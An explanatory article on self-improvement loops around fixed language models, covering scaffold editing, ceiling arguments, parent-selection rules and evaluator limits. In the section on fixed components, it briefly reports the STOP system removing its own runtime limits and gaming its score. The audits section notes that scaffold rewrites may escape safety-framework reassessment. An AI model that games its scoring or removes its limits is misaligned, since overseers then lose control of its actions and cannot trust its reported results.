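# Self-improvement around a fixed language model: how far it can go, and how following a single candidate biases the search

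## The improvement loop around a fixed model

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, its weights, which its developers set by training. People who use a model for real work surround it with more software: prompts, tools for running commands and editing files, a memory, tests, and control code that links them. Researchers call this software the scaffold, or the harness. Because the scaffold is made of text and code, which language models can write, a system can rewrite its own scaffold, test the result and start again from the new version. If the model's weights stay the same throughout such a run, the model is called fixed, or frozen.

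A better scaffold alone can improve a model's performance a good deal. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI systems built scaffolds for a target model with fixed weights. On one platform, GPT Codex, scaffolds built by stronger models raised the target's score by 0.31, and scaffolds the target built for itself raised it by 0.17.

It is not settled whether a loop around a fixed model can keep improving or must reach a ceiling. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) compares the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to his workshop. Better tools let him do more, but they don't make his hands more skilful. It is also unclear how the choice of search method affects a loop. A loop produces many candidates, which are versions of the thing it is improving, and it can either follow one at a time or keep a population and build on any member. We don't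 know how much a loop loses, if anything, by following one.

### One round of the loop

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs for mathematics and engineering, is a convenient example, because Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, print its central loop as six lines of code. In words, one round goes like this:

1. The control code picks a parent from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
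2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores and some instructions.
3. The language model replies with an edit, usually as blocks of old code to find and new code to put in their place.
4. The control code applies the edit to the parent, which gives a child program.
5. The evaluator runs the child and scores it.
6. The child and its score go into the database, and the next round begins.

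Novikov and colleagues illustrate this with a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt contains the current version, with an accuracy of 0.862, and an earlier one with 0.796. The model's output describes the network as too small, replaces its three main blocks with six, and swaps the training algorithm for a variant meant to reduce overfitting. The evaluator then tests whether these changes help.

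The evaluator is the test or benchmark that scores a candidate. In AlphaEvolve, the user normally supplies it, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as deterministic code that runs a program and assigns it a number. This code can be very simple. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) presents FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system that searched for the largest possible cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points on a grid with three values per dimension, with no three points in a line. A hand-written skeleton starts with an empty set and keeps adding the allowed point with the highest priority, while the model rewrites only the function that assigns priorities. The evaluator counts the points in the resulting set. Starting from a function that gave every point the same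 priority, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known at the time.

Language models also produce plausible nonsense, and the evaluator keeps it from accumulating. FunSearch discards any program that crashes, runs too long or returns an invalid answer. Testing costs money, sometimes more than the model does. FunSearch drew about a million samples from its model, whereas AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, but testing a single candidate can take on the order of 100 compute-hours. A fair comparison between two search methods has to hold spending on both the model and testing equal.

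### What stays fixed and what changes

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent at step *t* as a pair, A<sub>t</sub> = (θ<sub>t</sub>, Σ<sub>t</sub>), where θ stands for the weights and Σ for the scaffold, which consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. In a loop around a fixed model, θ<sub>t+1</sub> = θ<sub>t</sub> and only Σ changes. The change also has to last beyond the task, so a note in a file that the next version will read counts, but a chain of reasoning that disappears when the task ends does not.

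The evaluator and the rule for choosing parents usually stay fixed too, even in ambitious systems. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let their agents edit nearly all of their own code, but in the main experiments the agents could not change the evaluation procedure or the choice of parents. The researchers fixed the choice of parents to isolate the effect of self-editing. A more practical reason to keep parts of a system fixed is that it may remove limits it can edit. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) at first wrote the limits on running time and model calls into code their system could rewrite. Later versions dropped the limits and tried to game the score, so the researchers moved the limits into the description of the scoring function.

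A model with fixed weights can still suggest different edits in different rounds. Its proposal distribution, *q(c | p)*, gives the probability that it produces child *c* when shown parent *p* and a given prompt. A new parent, a better prompt or a new tool brings different edits within reach. The dispute about ceilings is mainly about how far such changes can extend what the model can produce.

### Task programs and agents

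The loop can work on two kinds of object. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the candidate is a program that solves a task, such as building a large cap set. A better cap-set program does not improve the system that wrote it, so the same model with the same scaffold writes the next edit.

In the other case the candidate is the agent's own code, and now the thing that makes the edits is also the thing that they change. STOP shows the structure clearly. An improver *I* is a program that takes a scoring function *u*, a starting solution *s* and a language model *L*, and returns what should be a better solution:

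s′ = I(u, s, L)

The score of an improver, û(I), is the average score of the solutions it returns on a set of tasks. But an improver is itself a piece of code with a score, so Zelikman and colleagues hand it to itself:

I<sub>t</sub> = I<sub>t−1</sub>(û, I<sub>t−1</sub>, L)

Only this second arrangement is self-improvement in the strict sense. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) likewise do not count a system as self-improving if a separate, unchanging agent improves the agent that does the task. Zelikman and colleagues are stricter, saying that STOP falls short of full recursive self-improvement because the language model never changes.

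Editing the agent is attractive because gains might compound, since a better coding agent might also write better edits to its own code. Compounding is most plausible for coding agents, because the tasks they are tested on and self-editing require similar skills. Zhang and colleagues point out in *Hyperagents* that an agent that gets better at writing poetry need not get better at modifying its own code. They therefore put the part that does the task and the part that writes the edits into one program, and make all of it editable. Even within programming, Zelikman and colleagues note that an improver that does better on its tasks need not be better at improving itself, so scores in a single run can go down as well as up.

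Experiments with task programs are still relevant to the search question. Whatever the candidate is, the loop draws edits from a proposal distribution, scores the results and chooses what to edit next, and it can get stuck in the same ways. Task programs are also far easier to study, since many run in seconds or minutes. Robeyns and colleagues spent about $7,000 on one 15-round run with a self-editing agent, and at that price few groups will repeat a run often enough to tell a good search rule from a lucky one.

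The evidence from task programs does not carry over perfectly to agents. *q* is the same function throughout a run on a task program, where only the parent changes, but each candidate agent has its own *q*. A bad edit to a task program leaves the editor just as able to repair it, while a bad edit to an agent may damage the editor. Careless choices of parent therefore probably do more harm with agents.

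### Three rules for choosing the parent

In the pseudocode below, `edit(x)` means the fixed model edits program `x` or, if `x` is an agent, `x` edits a copy of itself. A child "works" if it runs and, if it is an agent, can still edit code.

The latest-version rule always continues from the newest working version, whatever its score:

```
current = start
repeat:
    child = edit(current)
    score(child)
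    if child works:
        current = child
```

The best-so-far rule, also called greedy hill climbing, continues from the highest scorer:

```
best = start
repeat:
    child = edit(best)
    if child works and score(child) > score(best):
        best = child
```

The archive rule keeps every working version and draws the next parent from the whole collection:

```
archive = {start}
repeat:
    parent = draw(archive)    # favours high scores
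    child = edit(parent)
    if child works:
        add child and its score to archive
```

Ordinary coding agents mostly follow the latest-version rule by default. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues observe that each patch goes on top of the last one, and the newest draft replaces earlier ones. Robeyns and colleagues use the best-so-far rule for their self-editing agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent that rewrites its own code, uses the archive rule.

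The latest-version rule and the best-so-far rule are both single-lineage search, because each carries forward one candidate at a time. But they fail in nearly opposite ways, so evidence against one is not necessarily evidence against the other.

Suppose an agent solves 20 of 100 test tasks. An edit reorganises its file-handling code and lowers the score to 18, but the new layout makes possible a second edit that would raise it to 26. The version with 18 is a stepping stone, meaning a version that scores no better than its parent but can lead to one that does. The best-so-far rule discards it. If the model is unlikely to propose both changes at once, and no other likely edit helps, the version with 20 is a local optimum and the run stays there. The latest-version rule keeps the version with 18 and can go on to reach 26. However, it would also have accepted an edit that cut the score to 8 and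 led to no improvement, and every later version would have descended from that one. An archive keeps the versions with 20, 18 and 8 and can return to any of them, but it uses some of its rounds on parents that turn out to be useless.

One edit in the run by Robeyns and colleagues made their agent worse. Version 12 solved 44% of a sample of 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, but version 13 solved only 27%. A latest-version loop would have continued from version 13, but theirs went back to an earlier, better agent, and version 14 reached 53%.

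Which agent counts as best depends on the evaluator. Robeyns and colleagues give the benchmark score half the weight and cost and speed a quarter each, with time measured against a limit of 300 seconds per problem. Under that formula, an agent that solves ten percentage points more of the tasks than another but takes 60 seconds longer on each gets the same overall score, so the best-so-far rule would not prefer it. A search that follows a single lineage can still use its earlier results. Their agent always edits the best version so far, but it stores all earlier versions with their results and reads through them before it proposes a change.

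Several arrangements lie between one lineage and a full archive. Independent restarts run a single-lineage loop several times from the same starting point and keep the best final result. Parallel attempts draw several children from the same parent in one round and keep the best child. STOP starts with parallel attempts, since its first improver prompts the model for several new versions and returns the highest-scoring one, which then replaces the improver. With a budget of 80 evaluations, a researcher could run one lineage for 80 rounds, eight separate lineages for ten rounds each, or one lineage for ten rounds with eight attempts per round. Width is the number of parallel runs or attempts, and depth is the number of successive rounds.

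Extra attempts help when good edits are rare but possible. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of beating the parent, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or about 57%. At a true local optimum, each attempt's chance is close to zero, so eight attempts are little better than one. A restart may avoid that optimum because its early edits can lead somewhere else, but it cannot use what another run has found. FunSearch keeps several separate populations, called islands, and shares some results between them. It periodically empties the worst half of the islands and refills each with a copy of one of the best programs from the surviving islands.

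### From proofs to tests

The idea of a machine that rewrites itself is much older than language models, and its best-known formal version, the Gödel machine, does not need an archive. In Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003), the machine starts with one program for its task and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, the available knowledge of the environment, and a utility function that measures expected future success. The proof searcher works through pairs of a possible rewrite and a possible proof. When it finds a proof that making the rewrite now yields more utility than leaving the code alone, the machine rewrites itself, and the new code may replace the proof searcher too. Leaving the code alone includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so an acceptable rewrite must beat that option as well. Schmidhuber therefore says that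 the method is not greedy and has no local maxima.

The Gödel machine has to ignore every improvement it cannot prove, either because its axioms are too weak or because time runs out. That would rule out almost every change to a modern coding agent. Nobody can prove, for example, that a new search tool will help a language model fix bugs rather than confuse it. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore drops the proof requirement and tests each rewrite on coding benchmarks. Ren and colleagues trace this kind of testing to work by Schmidhuber and others in the 1990s on learning systems that undid changes to themselves unless the changes came with a lasting rise in the rate of reward.

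A benchmark score is much weaker evidence than Schmidhuber's proof. It reflects how a version does today on a sample of tasks, plus some luck, but not what later edits could make of that version. The Gödel machine can keep a single copy of itself because the proof already accounts for the alternatives. A loop that relies on tests has to account for them when it chooses which versions to modify.

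## Mathematical arguments for and against a ceiling

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give the simplest argument that a self-improving loop must run out of room. Let *V* be a measure of quality that can never exceed some bound *B*, and suppose that round *t* raises its expected value by at least η<sub>t</sub>, a positive amount. After *T* rounds, quality has risen from its starting value V<sub>0</sub> by at least the sum of these gains, and it still cannot exceed *B*. So, however large *T* is,

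η<sub>1</sub> + η<sub>2</sub> + … + η<sub>T</sub> ≤ B − V<sub>0</sub>

The gains must shrink to zero, because infinitely many positive gains would otherwise add up to an infinite total. A loop that starts at 0.20 under a bound of 0.60 can gain at most 0.40 in total, so at most four rounds can gain 0.10 or more, and at most forty can gain 0.01 or more.

The theorem limits the total gain but doesn't determine when gains occur. A loop may gain almost nothing for fifty rounds and then gain 0.15 in one. Large gains must eventually become rare, but each gain need not be smaller than the last.

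### A ceiling for fixed weights

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues turn this into a claim about fixed models by making two assumptions about a system with weights *W*. The first is that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of edits the system can reach, even though the weights stay the same. In their example, an agent stuck on a test that fails at random writes a small script that runs the test in isolation. In later rounds, it can use the script to check patches it could not check before. The second assumption is that the weights impose a limit, V\*(W), which no result can exceed whatever scaffold the model builds.

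The system therefore levels off at or below V\*(W), and only a change to the weights or the architecture can take it further. It can level off and start climbing again several times before then.

Suppose an agent starts with a score of 0.20, its current scaffold allows at most 0.60, and each round closes 30% of the remaining gap. (The 30% is illustrative, since the theorem implies no particular rate.) After *t* rounds the score is 0.60 − 0.40 × 0.7<sup>t</sup>. By round 10 the agent is gaining less than 0.005 a round. It then writes a code-search tool, which raises the limit to 0.80.

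| Round | Limit of the scaffold | Score | Gain in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.200 | – |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.320 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.404 | 0.084 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.463 | 0.059 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.589 | 0.005 |
| 11 | 0.80 | 0.652 | 0.063 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.696 | 0.044 |
| 13 | 0.80 | 0.728 | 0.031 |

The gain in round 11 is about thirteen times the gain in round 10, although nobody has retrained the model. Fitting a curve to the first ten rounds would have given a ceiling of 0.60, but that was the limit of one scaffold. If V\*(W) is 0.85, better tools can still add a little, but they cannot raise performance above that value.

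### The bound applies to retrained models too

An agent cannot solve more than 100% of its test tasks, so its gains on a percentage score must shrink to zero even if its developers keep retraining the model. Similarly, the eight-dimensional grid has only 3<sup>8</sup> = 6,561 points, so no method can keep finding larger cap sets in it forever. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that keeping the model fixed creates the ceiling.

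Its proof also does not use the set of reachable edits. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe their result as showing that revision levels off when that set stays fixed, but the levelling off depends on the score having a maximum. If a loop's only possible edit adds one to a counter, and its score is the number on the counter, the score rises for ever even though the set of edits never changes. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues accept that their argument needs a bounded score, which they compare to an exam marked out of a hundred. For an unbounded measure such as transactions per second, they still expect, but do not prove, that progress will flatten because the system will overfit to a fixed set of tests and further improvements will get harder to find.

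The argument's implications for fixed models in particular therefore depend on V\*(W). A percentage scale always has a limit, at 100%, so assuming that a limit exists is informative only if V\*(W) lies well below the top of the scale. Nobody has measured V\*(W) for any model. It would be hard to measure because it is a limit over every scaffold the model could build. Testing one scaffold shows only that the limit is at least as high as that scaffold's score, and even if many scaffolds fail, an untested one might work.

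### Several agents instead of one

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also ask whether several agents, each with its own scaffold, could together exceed the limit. They prove that picking the best result from *k* agents reaches the highest of the individual ceilings but never exceeds it, so extra agents can only speed up the improvement. They had conjectured that picking the best result could exceed that ceiling, but found a counterexample when they checked the argument with the proof checker Lean.

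"Ceiling" here means the best result an agent can reach on any task, not its average over a benchmark. Suppose one agent can solve only task A and another only task B. Each solves one task perfectly, so each has a ceiling of 1, and so does the pair, as the theorem requires. But each agent alone scores 50% on the two tasks, while picking the better answer on each task scores 100% if the evaluator can recognise a right answer. So the theorem does not show that selection is useless on a benchmark. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude from it that developers should upgrade the model before they add more agents, which may be good advice but doesn't follow for benchmark averages. The theorem has more force when the loop works on a single problem, such as finding one large cap set.

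A majority vote can beat the best agent without any evaluator if the agents fail on different tasks. The vote is right on every task exactly when fewer than half of the agents fail any given task. For example, if three agents each fail a different one of three tasks, each agent scores 67% and their vote scores 100%. If all three fail the same task, the vote fails it too.

Real agents often fail together. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compared 30 agents, all built on two Claude models, on 55 software tasks. All 30 failed on at least one task, and at least half failed on 23 of the tasks. Among the agents built on the stronger model, voting lowered the error rate only slightly, from 14.7% for the average agent to 14.5%. The study did not test models from different companies, which might have more varied weaknesses. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they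 do. A second model helps only if it does better on the problems that the first still fails, and on a set of mathematics problems, the per-problem success rates of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.80.

### What a scaffold can express

The main reply to the ceiling argument is based on the fact that a scaffold is a program. Zhang and colleagues point out that their Darwin Gödel Machine edits Python code, and that Python is Turing-complete, meaning it can express any computation. In principle, then, the agent could build any machine a computer can simulate. It could even write a program that trains a new language model, though they leave that for future work. The weights would then no longer be fixed.

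Theory supports the claim about expression. A deterministic language model that reads a limited amount of text at a time is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, and such machines cannot carry out every algorithm. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) combined an existing model with an external memory and a set of prompts, without changing any weights, and showed that the combination can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) study transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and prove that no single transformer with finite numerical precision can do arithmetic on inputs of unlimited length. But for any Turing machine there is an agent, made of such transformers plus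 memory, simple tools and a loop, that computes the same thing.

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, consider the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one given point to another in a network of *N* points joined by arrows. With the scaffold, the model only has to look up whether an arrow joins two points. The scaffold keeps a list of the points it has reached and works outwards from them, querying the model about one possible arrow at a time. This is breadth-first search, and it always finds the answer with at most *N*<sup>2</sup> queries. Without the scaffold, a transformer of fixed depth fails on some networks if the length of its written reasoning can grow only with the logarithm of the input's length. The proof of this failure relies on a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory.

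The result makes it more plausible that a scaffold can extend what a fixed model can do. Gai and colleagues also tested this on competition mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that solved about 31% of the problems in one attempt. A scaffold that called the model 85 times and merged its answers solved 43.6%. When they trained the same model to imitate the scaffold in a single pass, its accuracy levelled off near 36%. A larger model closed the gap, as did a longer chain of reasoning in other experiments, so some of what a scaffold adds can also be achieved in other ways.

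But in the network example, ordinary code does the searching and the model does almost nothing. A scaffold for playing chess could even contain a chess engine that never calls the model. A scaffold around a weak model can express the same programs as a scaffold around a strong one, so if V\*(W) meant the quality of the best program a scaffold can express, it would not depend on *W*.

Some theorems place a ceiling on what a self-improving system can compute, but it is too high to matter here. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes one showing that a system that only revises itself internally cannot leave its present class of computation without something like an external oracle. An agent written in Python can already express everything an ordinary computer can do, so the result doesn't help predict whether the agent can go from solving 50% of its tasks to solving 90%.

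### What the model is likely to propose

*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) notes that language models with the usual output function give every string of tokens, the fragments of text they produce, a probability above zero, so the model could in principle write any scaffold. A better scaffold should therefore count as reachable only if the model has a useful probability of writing it. An edit with a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt will take the loop about a thousand attempts on average, but no realistic budget is large enough if the chance is one in 10<sup>30</sup>. Under this definition, V\*(W) depends on the budget as well as the weights.

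*BOReFT* (Agarwal, Angell and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by defining its ceiling through average scores. It steers a frozen model by adjusting the model's internal activations and looks for the setting with the best average score, so a one-in-a-trillion lucky output hardly counts. The gap between the best possible score and the average score at the current setting has two parts. The model and the range of settings determine one part, which searching within that range cannot reduce. Better search can close the rest. When a scaffold loop levels off, the scores alone do not show whether it has reached a limit of its model or is searching badly.

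*Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) provides some direct evidence that models propose a narrow range of edits. In the study, language models repeatedly changed small programs that controlled an agent on a grid, for 300 steps per run. There were no scores, and every valid change was kept, so the results reflect only the models' own tendencies. In 87% of the runs, more than 93% of the changes led back to a program structure that had already appeared. Mostly the models swapped details, such as left for right, inside the same few templates. A traditional method that replaces random parts of a program did not converge in this way. A real self-improvement loop also feeds scores and error messages back to the model, which may push it towards new structures, and a full programming language offers more of them. But the loop benefits little from that wider range if the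 model keeps proposing the same few programs.

A scaffold can make good proposals more likely. *ImProver 2* (2026) describes a system that rewrites formal proofs, for example to make them shorter. A scaffold that supplied relevant context and the state of the proof raised one model's improvement in length from 0.118 to 0.236, taking the best of 16 attempts in each case. This is close to the ceiling argument's assumption about scaffolds, but it doesn't show whether the scaffold made new rewrites possible or produced in 16 attempts what the model alone would have found in 200.

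The model also has to use whatever the loop builds. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) measures the ability to write scaffold updates separately from the ability to use them, in seven models on three benchmarks. Weak and strong models wrote about equally useful updates, but weak models gained little from them. They often failed to call on the new material, or called on it and then didn't follow it. This fits the idea that the weights set a limit, though here the limit is on using scaffolds rather than writing them. The finding about writing may not be general, since stronger models built better scaffolds in *AI4AI at Test-Time*.

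### What the evaluator can recognise

Even a model that proposes the right edit gains nothing if the evaluator cannot pick it out. Iyengar gives an exact formula for a simple case. A model draws many candidate answers to a task, each correct with probability *p*. A checker accepts correct answers with probability τ and wrong ones with probability *f*, and the system submits one of the accepted answers at random. As the number of candidates grows, the chance that the submitted answer is correct approaches

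τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

and never exceeds it. Suppose the model is right 10% of the time, and the checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. The limit is then 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or about 67%. With enough attempts the model is almost certain to have produced a correct answer, but a third of the time the system will submit a wrong one.

The gap can be large in practice. Iyengar reports that when Llama-3-8B-Instruct makes many attempts at each mathematics problem, at least one attempt is correct for 98% of the problems, but a majority vote among the attempts is correct for only about 43%. Adding more checkers may not help much, since in another test a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. If the checker never accepts a wrong answer, *f* is zero and the limit disappears. This is true for cap sets, which code can check exactly. Checks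 on coding agents' work are less reliable, because a faulty patch can pass an incomplete set of tests.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a more general limit. No program can consider every possible self-modification, always reach a decision, accept only improvements, and accept every improvement. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does not meet the last condition, because it misses improvements it cannot prove. The theorem does not apply to practical loops, because they test a limited number of proposals on a limited benchmark and can check every case. But these checks guarantee improvement only in the benchmark score. The paper also proves that a series of accepted changes can raise that score while true quality falls.

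A loop can run into more than one of these limits. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a frozen model that rewrites its own scaffold, and identifies two practical limits: how much feedback the environment provides and how capable the model is.

### What this means for audits

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues warn that an agent's changes to its own scaffold may not prompt a new assessment under safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies set out when and how they will test their models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all take scaffolds into account, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI commit to testing models with good ones. But as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues read the frameworks, the main triggers for a new assessment are events in training, such as the end of a post-training run or a fourfold increase in effective compute. An agent could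 rewrite its scaffold between assessments and become much more capable without any such event. The researchers acknowledge a partial exception in OpenAI's framework, which also covers agentic systems that substantially advance the frontier of capability, but applying it is a matter of judgement.

The inference is reasonable if scaffold changes can bring large gains, and the example with the code-search tool shows how a plateau could falsely reassure an auditor. It is less clear what an auditor should watch for. An agent can escape diminishing returns only if its set of reachable edits grows, but growth does not guarantee escape, so an audit that looks for growth will raise false alarms. Growth is also hard to define. Writing a unit test is ordinary coding, but running it can work like a new tool because it lets the agent check patches it could not check before. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues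 say they have no principled way to distinguish ordinary coding from adding a tool, and an auditor who flagged every new script would flag almost every coding session.

They propose an experiment to test whether scaffolds extend what a fixed model can do, but they do not run it. Their existing data cannot settle the question because, although their coding agents' gains shrank from round to round, the work of human programmers tailed off in a similar way before AI tools were available. The experiment would keep the model and tasks fixed while giving the agent more abilities in steps. The agent would start with no tools, then be able to run tests, then also search code, and finally write its own tools and keep them for later rounds. At each step, the researchers would record the gain per round and the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in many attempts.

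If the hypothesis is right, that share should level off under each fixed set of tools, and at a higher level when new tools extend the agent's reach. Only the agent that writes its own tools could reach a higher plateau during a run. If the share stays the same at every step, these scaffolds do not extend the model's reach, and an audit of the model alone misses nothing on them. Either result would test the assumption about scaffolds, but V\*(W) would remain unknown because a scaffold outside the experiment might do better.

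## Why a single lineage can get stuck, and when a population helps

A loop can level off well below any limit its model imposes because of which versions it edits. Suppose a coding agent passes 50 of its 100 tests. Change A makes its search tool return results in a new format, and change B makes the rest of the agent expect that format. Either change alone breaks something, so the agent scores 47 with only A and 48 with only B, but 60 with both.

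In each round, the model switches only change A on or off with probability 0.45, only change B with probability 0.45, and both with probability 0.01. Otherwise it changes nothing. The scores in this example are exact, but on a real benchmark a version may reach 50 partly by luck.

### Two changes that only work together

Under the best-so-far rule, the loop rejects each change on its own, because 47 and 48 are below 50. It moves only when the model makes both changes in one proposal, which takes 1/0.01 = 100 proposals on average. Drawing several proposals per round doesn't change that average. Restarting doesn't either, because every new run starts at the same 50 with the same odds.

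Now suppose an archive already holds all three lower versions. The loop edits the best of them four times out of five, and one of the other two the rest of the time. From a version with one change, the model only has to add the other. The chance of reaching 60 in any round is therefore

0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.098

and the loop needs about 10 rounds. An archive that starts with only the original version needs about 11, because the model produces one of the two stepping stones almost immediately.

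The latest-version rule reaches 60 in only about 4 rounds, because it accepts the drop to 47 or 48 and then has a 45% chance per round of completing the pair. But the next round has a 91% chance of undoing at least one of the changes, and in the long run the loop spends only a quarter of its rounds at 60. Saving a copy of the best version preserves the result, but most later edits will still start from a worse version.

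The archive's advantage depends on what else it holds. If it also contains fifty versions that don't lead to success, and the loop picks at random among everything except the best, the chance of success falls to about 0.011 per round. Success then takes 87 rounds on average, which is hardly better than under the best-so-far rule.

On a smooth landscape, the archive is slower than the best-so-far rule. For example, if 20 improvements must be made in order and the model makes the next one with probability 0.45 per attempt, the best-so-far rule needs about 44 rounds. The archive needs about 56, because it spends a fifth of its rounds on older versions, whose children can at best repeat improvements already made.

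*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) adds exploration to the best-so-far rule in much the same way, by sometimes drawing the parent at random from all the programs tested so far. Unlike the random draw in the example, this one can pick the best program again.

### What single-lineage bias is

In round *t*, a single-lineage loop draws its next candidate from q(c | p<sub>t</sub>), where p<sub>t</sub> is the one version it is carrying forward. An archive draws from a mixture,

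w<sub>1</sub> q(c | p<sub>1</sub>) + w<sub>2</sub> q(c | p<sub>2</sub>) + …

where w<sub>i</sub> is the chance of choosing version *i* as the parent. Single-lineage bias is the difference this makes to which candidates a loop tests, when the model, the evaluator and the budget are the same.

The best-so-far rule biases the search partly by rejecting stepping stones, as with 47 and 48 above. A single lineage also depends heavily on its starting point and early choices, because every later version descends from them. Since each proposal edits the current parent, a loop that has spent fifty rounds refining one design will mostly test variations on that design, a pattern that studies of long agent runs describe as an "idea basin". The latest-version rule doesn't reject stepping stones, but it too tests only edits to one version at a time.

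This bias isn't always harmful. On the staircase, the best-so-far rule is faster because it concentrates on one version. The bias hurts the search when better candidates lie in a direction that the current parent is unlikely to lead to.

Packing problems are often like this. In *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026), the task was to fit eleven unit hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. A language model wrote functions that create, improve and randomly disturb an arrangement, and an ordinary search program called them. Because the final result depends heavily on where the search begins, the program tried ten starting arrangements and continued from the best. The run found two packings with quite different structures, whose outer hexagons had sides of 3.9269 and 3.9245, both smaller than AlphaEvolve's 3.9301. A search that only refined the first packing would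 probably have missed the second.

### A dead end for one editor may be a step for another

Whether a version is a local optimum depends on the model making the edits as well as on the scores. In the example, 50 is a local optimum only because the model so rarely makes both changes together. If a better model made both with probability 0.2, the best-so-far rule would need 5 rounds and the archive 4. With a probability above 0.45, the best-so-far rule would be faster.

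*Evolution through Large Models* (2022) tests this directly by comparing two ways of repairing a short function in a single edit. The correct function adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. The test versions had up to five bugs. Four of the possible bugs were wrong variable names, and the fifth changed the two to a three. One repair method was a traditional mutation operator, which changes code at random. The other was a language model with 300 million parameters, trained on changes that human programmers had made to code.

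The random operator's success rate fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and with all five it never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. The language model could repair all five at once. Adding more wrong-name bugs hardly affected its success rate, but the fifth bug, a different type, lowered it. A loop that gave no credit for partial repairs would have been stuck at the five-bug version if it used random edits, but not if it used the language model.

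The experiment favours the model, though, because a reader can tell from the broken function what it should have been, and training on human edits teaches the model to restore familiar code. If two changes belonged to an unfamiliar design, the model might still be very unlikely to make them together.

Language models also tend to repeat themselves. In the unscored runs by Gurkan and colleagues, which in effect followed the latest-version rule, the models mostly fell into short loops, and one run ended by alternating between two programs. The strength of this tendency varied by model and prompt, but it appeared across 50 wordings of the instruction. An archive filled by such a model may therefore hold many versions that differ little from one another.

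### Theorems about crossing a valley

Computer scientists have studied this kind of trap mathematically for more than twenty years, mainly with evolutionary algorithms, which improve candidates by random variation and selection. The simplest, the (1+1) EA, keeps one string of *n* bits. In each round it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy independently with probability 1/*n*, and keeps the new string if it scores at least as well as the old one. This is the best-so-far rule, except that it also accepts ties.

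The standard test problem with a valley is the Jump function. If |x| is the number of ones in the string,

Jump<sub>k</sub>(x) = k + |x| when |x| ≤ n − k or |x| = n, and n − |x| otherwise

The score rises with each additional 1 in the string until only *k* zeros are left. Then it drops and keeps falling until the string is all ones, which is the best string. With *n* = *k* = 2, this has the same shape as changes A and B, because one change lowers the score and both together raise it above the start.

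At the edge of the valley, the (1+1) EA has to flip exactly the *k* remaining zeros in a single mutation. The probability of this is (1 − 1/n)<sup>n−k</sup> n<sup>−k</sup>, so the expected wait grows like n<sup>k</sup>. With 100 bits and a valley of width 4, the expected wait is about 260 million proposals.

A population does not automatically shorten the wait. Doerr (2020) proves in *Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima?* that a population that uses only mutation and always keeps its best members needs essentially the same number of evaluations as the (1+1) EA, unless *k* is very large. Strings in the valley have the lowest scores, so they never survive selection, and the optimum still has to come from a string with at least *k* zeros. The theorem applies to populations that discard their worst members, not to an archive that keeps every working version, like the one that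 helped in the example.

Discarding the best version doesn't reliably help either. Doerr also analyses "comma selection", in which all parents die and only the best children survive, and finds that it gives no advantage on Jump under any reasonable setting. If the algorithm rarely discards good strings, it behaves like one that always keeps its best, and if it discards them often, it can't make progress. The extreme case is a random walk, which keeps only the newest string and ignores scores, like the latest-version rule. Doerr notes that on any function with one best string, this walk takes about 1.58 × 2<sup>n</sup> steps to find it. With two changes there are only four versions, but with twenty the walk would take about 1.7 million steps.

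Populations do help on Jump once the algorithm uses crossover, which combines parents. In uniform crossover, each bit of the child comes from one of two parents at random. If two parents at the edge of the valley each have *k* zeros, all in different places, they differ in 2*k* positions. The child is all ones if it inherits the 1 at each of those positions, which has probability 4<sup>−k</sup>, or 1 in 256 for *k* = 4. In the agent example, combining the version with A and the version with B would give both changes a quarter of the time.

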